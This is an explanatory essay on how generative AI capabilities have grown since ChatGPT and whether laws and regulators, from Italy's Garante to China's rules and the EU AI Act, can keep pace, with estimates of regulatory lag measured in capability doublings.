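# Generative AI progress since ChatGPT and whether governance can keep pace

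## How models advance and how rules are made

Generative AI models are programs that learn patterns from very large collections of examples and use them to produce text, images, sound or software code. Most people first encountered one in November 2022, when the company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a language model. By early 2026, almost a billion people were using such systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. By then, the leading systems could pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine, which ChatGPT could not reliably do at its launch.

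Over the same years, legislatures have drafted laws on these models, companies have published safety promises, and governments have occasionally issued emergency orders. AI governance includes all of these. Judging whether it can keep pace requires understanding what makes each new model better than the last and how rules become binding.

### Building a model

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units with a number, called a weight, on each connection between them. In pre-training, developers feed the network an enormous body of text and have it predict what comes next. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a broad range of facts and patterns, but it does not yet follow instructions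 well.

Much of the remaining training is reinforcement learning. The developer has the model attempt a task, scores the attempt, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Scores for tone and helpfulness come from people's preferences. In mathematics and programming, a computer can score the attempts, for example by testing whether code works, so developers can train models on a huge number of problems without a human judge. Training with automatic scoring produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their clearest gains are in fields where a computer can check the answer, and experts disagree on how far those gains will carry over to other fields, such as legal work.

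Developers then give the model tools. An agent is a model inside a loop of ordinary software, known as scaffolding, that lets it search the web, run code, keep notes and look at the results before choosing its next action. Better scaffolding can make a model more capable without changing its weights. A test before release therefore measures the model with the tools available at the time, and those tools can improve after release.

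### Where the gains come from

A developer who wants a better model can spend more computation on training it, find methods that waste less of that computation, or spend more computation on each answer. (More and better data help too, and training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year.)

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is the easiest of these to count. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, finds that it has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 (doubling every 5.2 months) for frontier language models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a government that monitors construction can see a good part of the next increase in advance.

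Progress in algorithms is much harder to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as the reduction in compute needed to reach the same level of capability as software improves. Estimates of the yearly reduction vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2- to 6-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates 5-fold (95% interval 2 to 10) when it calibrates on Meta's LLaMA models and 4-fold (95% interval 1 to 10) when it calibrates on LLaMA 2, where a value of 1 would mean no progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is at the high end, with an estimate of 16- to 60-fold.

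Part of that spread comes from people measuring different things. The MIRI estimate tracks how fast the compute needed to match a capability level that some model has already reached falls over time. The 60-fold figure depends on subjective weights for the capability levels, so I would not rely on it.

How quickly other developers catch up still matters most for any rule meant to keep a dangerous capability in few hands, because it determines how soon a developer with a modest budget can afford what only the richest could before.

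Compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, but these rates may not multiply to 15-fold, because the gain from a better algorithm can depend on how much compute is used. The usual assumption is that a new method cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models of two designs, the LSTM, common in language work before 2017, and the transformer, on which most leading models now run. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one that took more compute. By their extrapolation, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data explain 88% of the efficiency gains (on a logarithmic scale) that they could reconstruct up to 2023. Most of the other innovations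 they tested each less than doubled efficiency.

If that is right, much of the apparent improvement in software comes from using bigger computers, and the benefit goes mainly to the firms that own them. But the largest transformer in the experiments had only about 29 million parameters, far fewer than any leading commercial model, so the conclusion depends heavily on extrapolation.

The newest way to improve a model's performance is to use more computation per answer. In an experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces, Muennighoff and colleagues let one model compute for longer on each question, and its scores on competition mathematics and PhD-level science rose substantially with no change to its weights. This complicates compute thresholds, which are rules that apply above a set amount of training compute, because a customer can buy extra performance after training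 has ended.

### The life of a rule

A rule begins when someone with power over the agenda notices a problem. Legislatures deal with only a small share of the issues before them in any session, and Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, write that headlines and political urgency influence the selection more than importance does. Often a problem reaches the agenda only after a disaster. With AI, evidence of problems also comes late, and developers have commercial reasons to keep much of it private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

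Drafters turn the worry into definitions that a court can apply, and those definitions stay fixed while the technology changes. When the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, it tied a graduated set of duties to the ozone standard then in force, although the same statute told the regulator to review that standard every five years. The regulator changed the standard in 1997, the duties no longer made sense, and years of litigation and repair followed. The European Union's AI Act had a similar problem. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter that relays reporting by the New York Times, notes that the Act was proposed in early 2021, before ChatGPT, with uses such as facial recognition in mind.

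A law passes only if a majority of legislators votes for the same text, so legislators can agree that a law is out of date and still deadlock over its replacement. Agencies that write detailed rules under a statute don't need a legislative majority, but in the United States they must consult the public and compile enough analysis to survive a court challenge. Marchant and colleagues report that this burden has grown over time.

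Even then, the rule may not bind anyone for years. Sometimes the delay is deliberate. California adopted a mandate for zero-emission cars in 1990 but had it start with model year 1998, because manufacturers first had to develop the cars. Regulators reviewed the mandate every two years and repeatedly postponed parts of it. Enforcement then takes staff, evidence and time in court. The European Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people, according to Parekh. In the American antitrust case against Microsoft, the appeals court observed in 2001 that it was judging conduct from six years earlier, in an industry where "six years seems like an eternity".

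Revision can be the slowest stage. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals, believing such substances were rare. Scientists soon found that about half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Courts refused to let regulators make exceptions for trivial risks, and Congress changed the law 38 years after passing it, in 1996.

These cases show how long a stage can last, but they are poor evidence of how long it usually lasts because Marchant and colleagues picked them to illustrate delay. Governments can also move quickly by applying an existing law to a new problem. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) describe an example in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the restriction ended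 within weeks after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart regard such improvised uses of old laws as a growing debt, because each one delays the writing of a suitable law. They also cite two legal scholars who find this kind of presidential action less transparent and less stable than ordinary regulation.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law and institutions that govern it. Marchant and colleagues attribute it to statutes written for a static world and to a slowdown in the bodies that could update them. Their evidence that technology is accelerating includes the doubling of transistors on a chip and a 100,000-fold fall in the cost of DNA sequencing over a decade. To show that the law lags, they rely on cases like those above and on a long list of experts who say that regulation in their field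 has fallen behind. This evidence is suggestive, but experts in a new technology are likely to notice the rules it lacks and overlook the old ones that still work.

They also concede that delay can be useful. A premature rule can lock in an inferior technology, and American courts had to rule on the safety of silicone breast implants before adequate data existed. Most of their remedies target particular stages. A sunset clause makes a statute expire on a set date, which forces legislators to revisit it. Under direct final rulemaking, an agency issues a rule without prior consultation and withdraws it if it receives substantial objections.

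Even a parliament that could legislate overnight would face a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in 1980. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his best-known line: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". In a technology's early years, lawmakers don't know what rules to write, and by the time the need is plain, firms and users depend on the technology and change is costly. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, attributes two recommendations to him, which are to make decisions that people can later correct and to keep several technical options open so that none becomes indispensable.

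*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that looks back over forty years of environmental and safety regulation, suggests that the dilemma is less disabling in practice than its starkest form implies. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before governments began to clean them up, but the controls did catch up. Regulators did well where the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar, as with air pollution. They also did well with nuclear power and civil aviation, where competent organisations run a limited number of standardised facilities and can build in layers of protection. The article finds the hardest cases among diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities, which comes close to describing a general-purpose AI model.

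The fit is not perfect. Fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud, and developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so there are few firms to watch as long as catching up stays expensive. But the article's good news comes with the condition that late regulation succeeds only where the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

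People who argue about AI governance tend to conflate three claims: that AI capabilities are growing fast, that they are growing faster than anyone's ability to understand and control the models, and that they are growing faster than the law can adapt. Any one of these can be true without the others.

Fast technical growth creates a legal gap only when it produces conduct or risks that existing rules don't cover. Transistor counts, for example, kept doubling for half a century without requiring a new law each time. Fast growth also doesn't have to lead to a loss of control if methods for testing and steering models improve at the same rate.

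Even if developers stopped training new models tomorrow, researchers would still poorly understand how the models already in use work internally, and tests before release would still be an unreliable guide to how models behave afterwards. A prompt and well-drafted law would not fix this, because a law can require developers to prove that a model is safe before anyone knows how to prove it.

Law can lag behind even a technology that barely changes. In 1973 an American government committee recommended that people should have a right to see and correct the records that others keep on them. Congress wrote these principles into law the following year, but only for federal agencies, and Ramzanali and Lenhart trace today's weak privacy protection against companies back to that choice. The delay came from politics and had little to do with how fast computers were improving.

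### Counting a lag in doublings

The significance of a two-year regulatory delay depends on how much changes in those two years. Regulatory lag, L, is the number of months from the appearance of a capability or risk to the date on which an enforceable rule on it applies, including any time between a law's passage and its application. If a measured quantity doubles every d months, it doubles L/d times during the lag and grows by a factor of 2^(L/d).

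The most common measure of model progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If a rule takes effect 24 months after the problem appears, and the time horizon doubles every 4 months, the horizon will double 6 times in between, a 64-fold increase. A model that could complete half-hour tasks when the problem appeared would by then have successors that complete 32-hour tasks, equal to four working days.

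The result is very sensitive to the doubling time, d. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a doubling time of about seven months over the previous six years. At that rate, the same 24 months allow only 3.4 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 11. Speeding up the law also helps. At 4 months per doubling, if a rule applies half a year sooner, the factor falls from 64 to about 23.

| Lag | Doubling time | Doublings | Growth in task length |
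|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 4 months | 6 | 64-fold |
| 18 months | 4 months | 4.5 | about 23-fold |
| 24 months | 7 months | 3.4 | about 11-fold |

A 64-fold increase in task length does not mean a 64-fold increase in danger. The measured tasks are mostly well-specified software work, while real projects involve incomplete information and coordination with other people. The length of task a system can handle also depends on the success rate required. In late 2025 the best systems succeeded half the time on tasks of just over two hours, but four times in five only on tasks of up to about 25 minutes. A criminal whose plan fails if one step fails may care more about the shorter figure.

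Danger also tends to rise in steps. Several doublings may add nothing to the risk of a given attack while an essential part of it remains out of reach, and one more may then supply that part, so the true factor could be well below 64 or well above it. Much depends on things outside the model. Nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in computer security, or how much the difficulty of laboratory work still holds back someone who has a model's advice on biological weapons. Danger can even rise without a doubling. When a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, the model's time horizon does not change, but users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot withdraw the model.

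## First responses to ChatGPT and GPT-4 (2022 to 2023)

When ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, it ran on a model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series. A month later, Bommarito and Katz (2022), in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, gave a model from that series the multiple-choice part of the US bar exam. The right answer was among its top two choices 71% of the time and its top three 88%, compared with 50% and 75% for random guessing among four options. They expected a language model to pass that part "in the near future". Less than three months later, on 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 and announced that it had passed a simulation of the whole exam, including the essays.

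### What GPT-4 added

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the two models on exams for people and on benchmarks for machines.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | about 10th percentile | about 90th percentile |
| GRE verbal (graduate admissions) | about 63rd percentile | about 99th percentile |
| GRE writing | about 54th percentile | about 54th percentile |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | below 5th percentile | below 5th percentile |
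| MMLU (multiple choice, 57 subjects) | 70.0% correct | 86.4% correct |
| HumanEval (short programming problems) | 48.1% solved | 67.0% solved |

GPT-4 could also take images as input. It scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal tests of factual accuracy, but it still invented facts. It scored no higher than GPT-3.5 on the GRE writing section and still ranked near the bottom in programming contests.

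OpenAI had forecast part of this improvement. It began with the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Its researchers trained small models by the same method, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve to the results:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute, L is the loss at the end of training, and a, b and c are constants. Because b is negative, the loss falls towards a floor, c, as compute grows. The curve, extended to GPT-4's compute, predicted the model's final loss very accurately. A similar curve, fitted to models with at most a thousandth of the compute, predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a subset of the HumanEval problems.

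A forecast of a model's loss doesn't show whether the model will pass the bar exam, let alone whether it will help someone build a weapon. The GPT-4 Technical Report acknowledges that some capabilities remain hard to predict, such as performance on a task called hindsight neglect. In this task, the model reads about a person who took a bet and must judge whether the decision was sensible given the odds, regardless of the outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse. That trend suggested GPT-4 would do worse still, but it answered almost every question correctly.

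OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, design, hardware, training data and training compute, citing competition and safety. It did say in its launch post that it had spent six months aligning GPT-4 before release, so some version of the model existed before the public saw ChatGPT. Measuring regulatory lag from a model's release therefore leaves out the months when only the developer knew what it could do.

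### The bar exam score, re-examined

The best-known claim about GPT-4 was that it scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam. OpenAI's technical report cites no source for that percentile, and the body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the score came close to the 90th percentile on a chart from a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July; in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were repeating it. Repeaters score much lower than first-timers, so the same score earns a higher percentile in February.

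Compared with July candidates, GPT-4 scored at about the 68th percentile. Martínez then estimated the spread of scores among first-time test takers, assuming a bell curve, and placed GPT-4 at the 62nd percentile. Among those who passed, GPT-4 was slightly below the middle (the paper gives both the 45th and 48th percentiles) and at the 15th percentile on the essays. He reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned the essay score because of how the original team had graded it.

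The researchers who ran the original test rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, a news report on the dispute. Neither side doubts that GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5, so the correction hardly affects the case that capabilities were growing fast. It matters more for the claim that the score showed GPT-4 could do a lawyer's job. Martínez points out that the exam tests general law, that lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions for a living, and that for a model that has absorbed so much text, a closed-book exam is in effect open-book.

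### The call for a six-month pause

Eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Physicist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped found the institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories by 29 March, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later passed 31,000.

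The open letter's argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems that can compete with human intelligence may pose profound risks to society. The letter cites academic research and warnings from the laboratories themselves.
2. Current systems are becoming competitive with people at general tasks. The evidence is the GPT-4 report and a study of the model by Microsoft researchers.
3. A change this large demands careful planning. Instead, laboratories are racing to build systems that nobody, including their creators, can "understand, predict, or reliably control".
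4. Unelected technology leaders should not be the ones to decide whether to automate away all jobs or to develop minds that might replace humans.
5. Developers should therefore build powerful systems only when they have good reason to believe that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. The larger the possible effects, the stronger the reasons must be.
6. OpenAI had written that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit the growth of compute. In the letter's view, that point had come.

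The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers. If they did not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, with outside audits, to ensure that systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Policymakers would set up specialised regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, and make developers liable for harm. The letter cites human cloning and changes to the human germline as precedents where society had already held back. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or to products already on the market.

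The evidence from GPT-4 supports some parts of the claim about understanding, prediction and control better than others. OpenAI could predict the model's loss and its success on some programming problems, but not which abilities would appear. It had some control over the model, and in the launch post it described its results at keeping a model within its guardrails as its best so far, though "far from perfect". The part about understanding was the hardest to dispute. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had reversed the trend on hindsight neglect, but could not explain how the weights produced the better answers.

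The six-month length also does not follow from the letter's premises. If developers should not proceed until they can justify confidence in safety, the pause should last until they can, and the letter gives no reason to expect that to take six months. It does call for "at least" six months, but nobody had a method for proving a model safe beyond reasonable doubt, so applying the standard literally would have meant a pause with no end date.

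### The objections, and what happened next

The first work on the letter's list of references is a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who publicly objected to the letter within days. They argued that it dwelt on imaginary future minds and neglected harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data and flooding the public with synthetic media. They wanted laws requiring developers to disclose their training data and model designs. The letter does mention propaganda and jobs, and it calls for watermarks and liability, so the two sides were closer on remedies than the tone of the exchange suggested. They disagreed over which harms to prioritize and whether talk of powerful digital minds helped the companies by advertising their products.

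Others thought a pause could not work. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the AI research group Google Brain, said that only governments could realistically make every laboratory stop, and he thought it bad policy for them to halt technologies they did not understand. The letter also gave no measure of what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The obvious measure was training compute, but OpenAI had just declined to publish that figure for GPT-4, so outsiders could not have checked which training runs exceeded it.

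Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the letter's premise. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called the dangers it described speculative and worried more about people relying on inaccurate tools and a few firms gaining too much power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, declined to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short.

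No major laboratory announced a pause. In April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, which it presented in December as better than GPT-4 on most benchmarks. Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company in July. No laboratory released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 during the six months, but only because the next ones weren't ready.

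The letter may have made it easier for officials to discuss extreme risks. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. How much the letter contributed to that is hard to know, since GPT-4 was alarming people without its help. (Calls to slow down returned in 2026, and by then leaders of the laboratories were making them.)

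### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted faster than any legislature. On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked its Italian users.

Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, list the grounds on which the authority, known as the Garante, restricted ChatGPT. OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no proper legal basis for training on that data. ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about people, although the law requires personal data to be accurate. OpenAI did not check users' ages, even though its own terms excluded children under 13. The Garante acted under the General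 Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which allows a national authority to restrict data processing while it investigates.

The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), a statement of 12 April, gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet several conditions. The company had to publish a clear notice, ask users' ages, and let people object to training on their data. It also had to let people correct false statements about themselves or, if correction was technically impossible, have the data erased. That last condition shows why it is hard to apply an older law to language models. Privacy law assumes that whoever holds a record can find the entry and fix it, but what a model has learned about a person is spread across its weights.

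OpenAI sent the Garante a list of its changes, and ChatGPT was available again in Italy on 28 April, the Italian news agency ANSA (2023) reported. The block had lasted about four weeks.

The Garante continued the investigation behind the order and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. Under the GDPR, a company whose main establishment is in an EU country answers to that country's regulator. OpenAI had no such establishment when ChatGPT launched, so any national authority could act. In February 2024 the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its European establishment, and the court held that the unfinished Italian case should then have moved to Ireland (PPC Land, 2026). The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

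According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the fine had been Europe's only final GDPR decision on the launch of generative AI. The Forum credits the 2023 order with changes made within weeks, including the privacy notice, the age check and a way to opt out of training. It also cites two cases from Ireland, where the regulator persuaded Meta to delay training on public posts for almost a year and went to court to stop X from training its chatbot, Grok, on Europeans' posts. Within about a month, X agreed to stop. These outcomes did not settle what the law requires of other companies, because only a final decision that survives in court can do that.

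### China's rules, one kind of service at a time

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, the day before the Garante's statement. The final *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August, about four months after the draft.

The draft changed considerably in those four months. It had required providers to ensure that training data and generated content were truthful, a standard that no language model could meet. The final text calls for effective measures to improve accuracy. It also exempts developers who do not offer their services to the public in mainland China, so the rules do not cover models used only inside a laboratory or company. PwC (2023) attributes the revisions to feedback on the draft and interprets them as showing a wish to support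 the industry as well as restrain it. In a legal study of the measures, Zou and Zhang describe the main concern as the safety and security of content on public-facing services. That includes political content. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment.

The 2023 measures are part of a series of Chinese rules on AI. China had already regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022 and synthetic images, voices and video in January 2023, and it began requiring labels on AI-generated content in September 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) reports that in March 2026 several regulators ordered organisations whose AI work raises ethical risks to set up ethics committees.

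The newest rule in the series covers services that simulate a human personality, such as AI companions. Chinese regulators opened a draft for comment on 27 December 2025 (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*, 2026). Five agencies issued the final text on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July, 200 days after the draft appeared. Providers that do not comply are liable (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*). Just Security, an American legal forum, reads the rule as an attempt to regulate emotional attachment directly. It recommends that the United States, where state laws have concentrated on children and suicide, treat emotional dependency as a risk for adults too.

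Narrow rules are quicker to write because each covers one kind of service and one set of complaints, and they are also easier to replace. But they come after people have started using a product, and the 2023 measures do little about a model whose capabilities are dangerous before anyone sells it. China has found it harder to produce a general AI law. The State Council put one on its legislative plan in June 2023, but two years later no draft had gone to the legislature.

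### An American order and a British institute

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed federal agencies to carry out dozens of tasks on AI. Its strictest requirement for companies relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president obtain information from industry for national defence. Developers of models above a compute threshold had to tell the government about their training runs, the protection of their model weights and the results of their safety tests. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting these reports. It did not require anyone to get permission to train or release a model.

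The executive order was quick to issue but also easy to revoke, because a president can do both without Congress. A regular reporting rule required public consultation, and the Commerce Department did not propose one until September 2024. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Britain at first argued against new law. A white paper in March 2023 left AI to existing regulators, each within its own field. In April the government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced models. On 1 and 2 November it hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, launched the AI Safety Institute at the summit. It grew out of the taskforce, and within about half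 a year of the funding announcement the government had a body that could recruit technical staff and test frontier models.

Britain gained expertise quickly, but the institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025) can examine a model before release only if the developer gives it access, and it has no power to stop the release. In July 2024 a new government promised legislation on the developers of the most powerful models. More than two years later, it has introduced no such bill.

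### Are existing powers faster than new laws?

The dates suggest that officials can use existing powers within weeks or months, while new statutes take years.

| Action | Date | Time since ChatGPT's launch | What it rested on | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order | 30 March 2023 | 4 months | The GDPR | OpenAI restored access after four weeks; a court annulled the later fine |
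| China's interim measures take effect | 15 August 2023 | 8.5 months | Agency rules under existing statutes | In force |
| US executive order | 30 October 2023 | 11 months | Presidential authority and a 1950 statute | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| UK AI Safety Institute | 2 November 2023 | 11 months | Government money and developers' consent | Still testing models, with no power to block them |

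Regulators that already had legal powers over ChatGPT did not always use them quickly. Spain, Poland and France had the same privacy law as Italy and opened investigations of ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, but none had published a final decision on its launch by March 2026. Canadian regulators took until May 2026 to find that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent. Italy's regulator was fast at first because it chose to use an emergency measure, but it also became slow once it had to prove its case.

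The quick actions also relied on laws that had taken years to make. The European Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012, and it did not apply until 2018. Although it was not written for generative AI, it allowed the Garante to act ten days after a data leak. Using an existing law works as long as the new problem resembles the one the law was written for. Training on people's data without telling them is plainly a privacy matter, but no privacy regulator could have used the GDPR to investigate whether GPT-4 might help someone attack a power grid.

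China shows that binding rules written for a new technology don't have to take years. Its agencies could issue them without a vote in the legislature, and had much less reason than an American agency to fear that a court would strike the rules down. The time a rule takes therefore depends heavily on how many people can block it. Some of those people are there to protect free expression or to stop a regulator from exceeding its powers, so removing them can weaken those safeguards.

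Britain could found an institute in months partly because doing so required nothing of any company, and the American order asked developers mainly for information. None of the four actions gave officials the power to halt a training run on safety grounds, which the open letter had called for if the laboratories refused to stop. The European Union was attempting a more ambitious measure, a statute imposing duties on AI developers across 27 countries. The Commission had proposed it in April 2021, Parliament added provisions for general-purpose models in June 2023, and negotiators were still arguing over those provisions when the Bletchley summit ended.

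## The EU AI Act from draft to enforcement (2021 to 2026)

The AI Act, which negotiators were still arguing over in November 2023, is the fullest test so far of whether a statute can keep up with this technology. Most governments had issued ethics guidelines and recommendations. Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the EU chose binding rules instead. The Act has a chapter on general-purpose models and several ways to update its rules without a new law. But it began as a product safety law, which caused some of its later problems.

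### Risk classes, and a model that fitted none of them

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The draft sorted uses of AI by the harm they could do. Allen & Overy's *A proposal for the Regulation of AI offers the first structured approach* (2021), a law firm's note on the draft, describes three classes: unacceptable, high, and low or minimal risk.

National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the final law's four risk levels. The law bans a few practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in schools. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants, scoring borrowers or running the safety functions of a medical device, are legal but carry strict requirements on design and monitoring. Chatbot providers must make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine. Most other AI falls into a minimal-risk class.

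The European Parliament's summary of the proposal describes a "single future-proof definition of AI", and the definition was broad enough to cover ChatGPT. But ChatGPT was hard to put in a risk class, because nobody can classify a product without knowing what it is for. A firm that sells CV-sorting software knows that its product is high-risk, whereas OpenAI sells a model that can sort CVs, write a poem or explain a diagnosis, and it doesn't know in advance which of these a customer will want.

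Lawmakers needed a separate category for general-purpose models because the alternatives had drawbacks. Treating every such model as high-risk would have required paperwork similar to a medical device's, even for a model used to write poetry. Leaving all the duties with the company that turned a model into a product, such as a CV sorter, would have made that company responsible for a model it usually can't retrain and whose training data it usually can't inspect.

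### The dispute of 2023

The Council, where national governments vote on EU laws, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch. It wanted to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems once the Commission had worked out how. Parliament went further in the version it adopted on 14 June 2023. That version would require developers of "foundation models", its term for large models that others build on, to assess and reduce risks before release and to register their models. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

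In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to binding duties for developers of AI models. They argued that the law should regulate applications, since the risk lies in what people do with a model, and that codes of conduct without penalties would be enough for the models themselves. They also worried about burdening European developers such as Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Supporters of binding duties replied that only the developer can test a model thoroughly and fix it. They argued that without such duties, every small firm that builds on the model inherits risks it can't see.

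The negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023 that was a compromise. It imposed binding duties on providers of general-purpose models but left the details to a code of practice that the providers could help shape. The heavier duties apply only to providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable or widespread enough to cause large-scale harm.

Every provider must keep technical documentation, tell the firms that build on its model what the model can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, though the provider can rebut that presumption. The European Commission says providers of models with systemic risk must also notify it of those models, evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious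 incidents and protect the models against attack. *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), from the news site Arab 48, explains that publishing a model under an open licence does not remove these extra duties.

### Forty months from GPT-4 to enforcement

| Date | Step | Full months since GPT-4's release |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 22 before |
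| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts duties for foundation models | 3 |
| 8 December 2023 | Political agreement | 8 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 16 |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply | 22 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 28 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 40 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses (originally August 2026) | 56 |
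| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) | 64 |

GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 125.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. By August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines, the best model scored about 162.5. Over 40 months, time horizons would grow by a factor of about 52 if they doubled every seven months, or about 1,000 if they doubled every four.

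Slow lawmaking explains less than half of the lag. After GPT-4's release, negotiators took just under nine months to agree, and legal drafting and the final votes took almost eight more. Legislators chose to phase the law in over the remaining 24 months so that companies could prepare and the Commission could hire people to supervise them. Shortening the phase-in would have reduced the lag more than passing the law faster.

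Like growth in task length, the 37-point rise doesn't measure danger, and it doesn't show that the rules were out of date when they arrived. A duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies equally to a model that scores 126 and one that scores 162. The result also depends on the date from which the lag is counted. Parekh recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release. Someone who thinks the serious risk began then would count a lag of four months for the enforcement powers and none for the duties, which had applied since August 2025.

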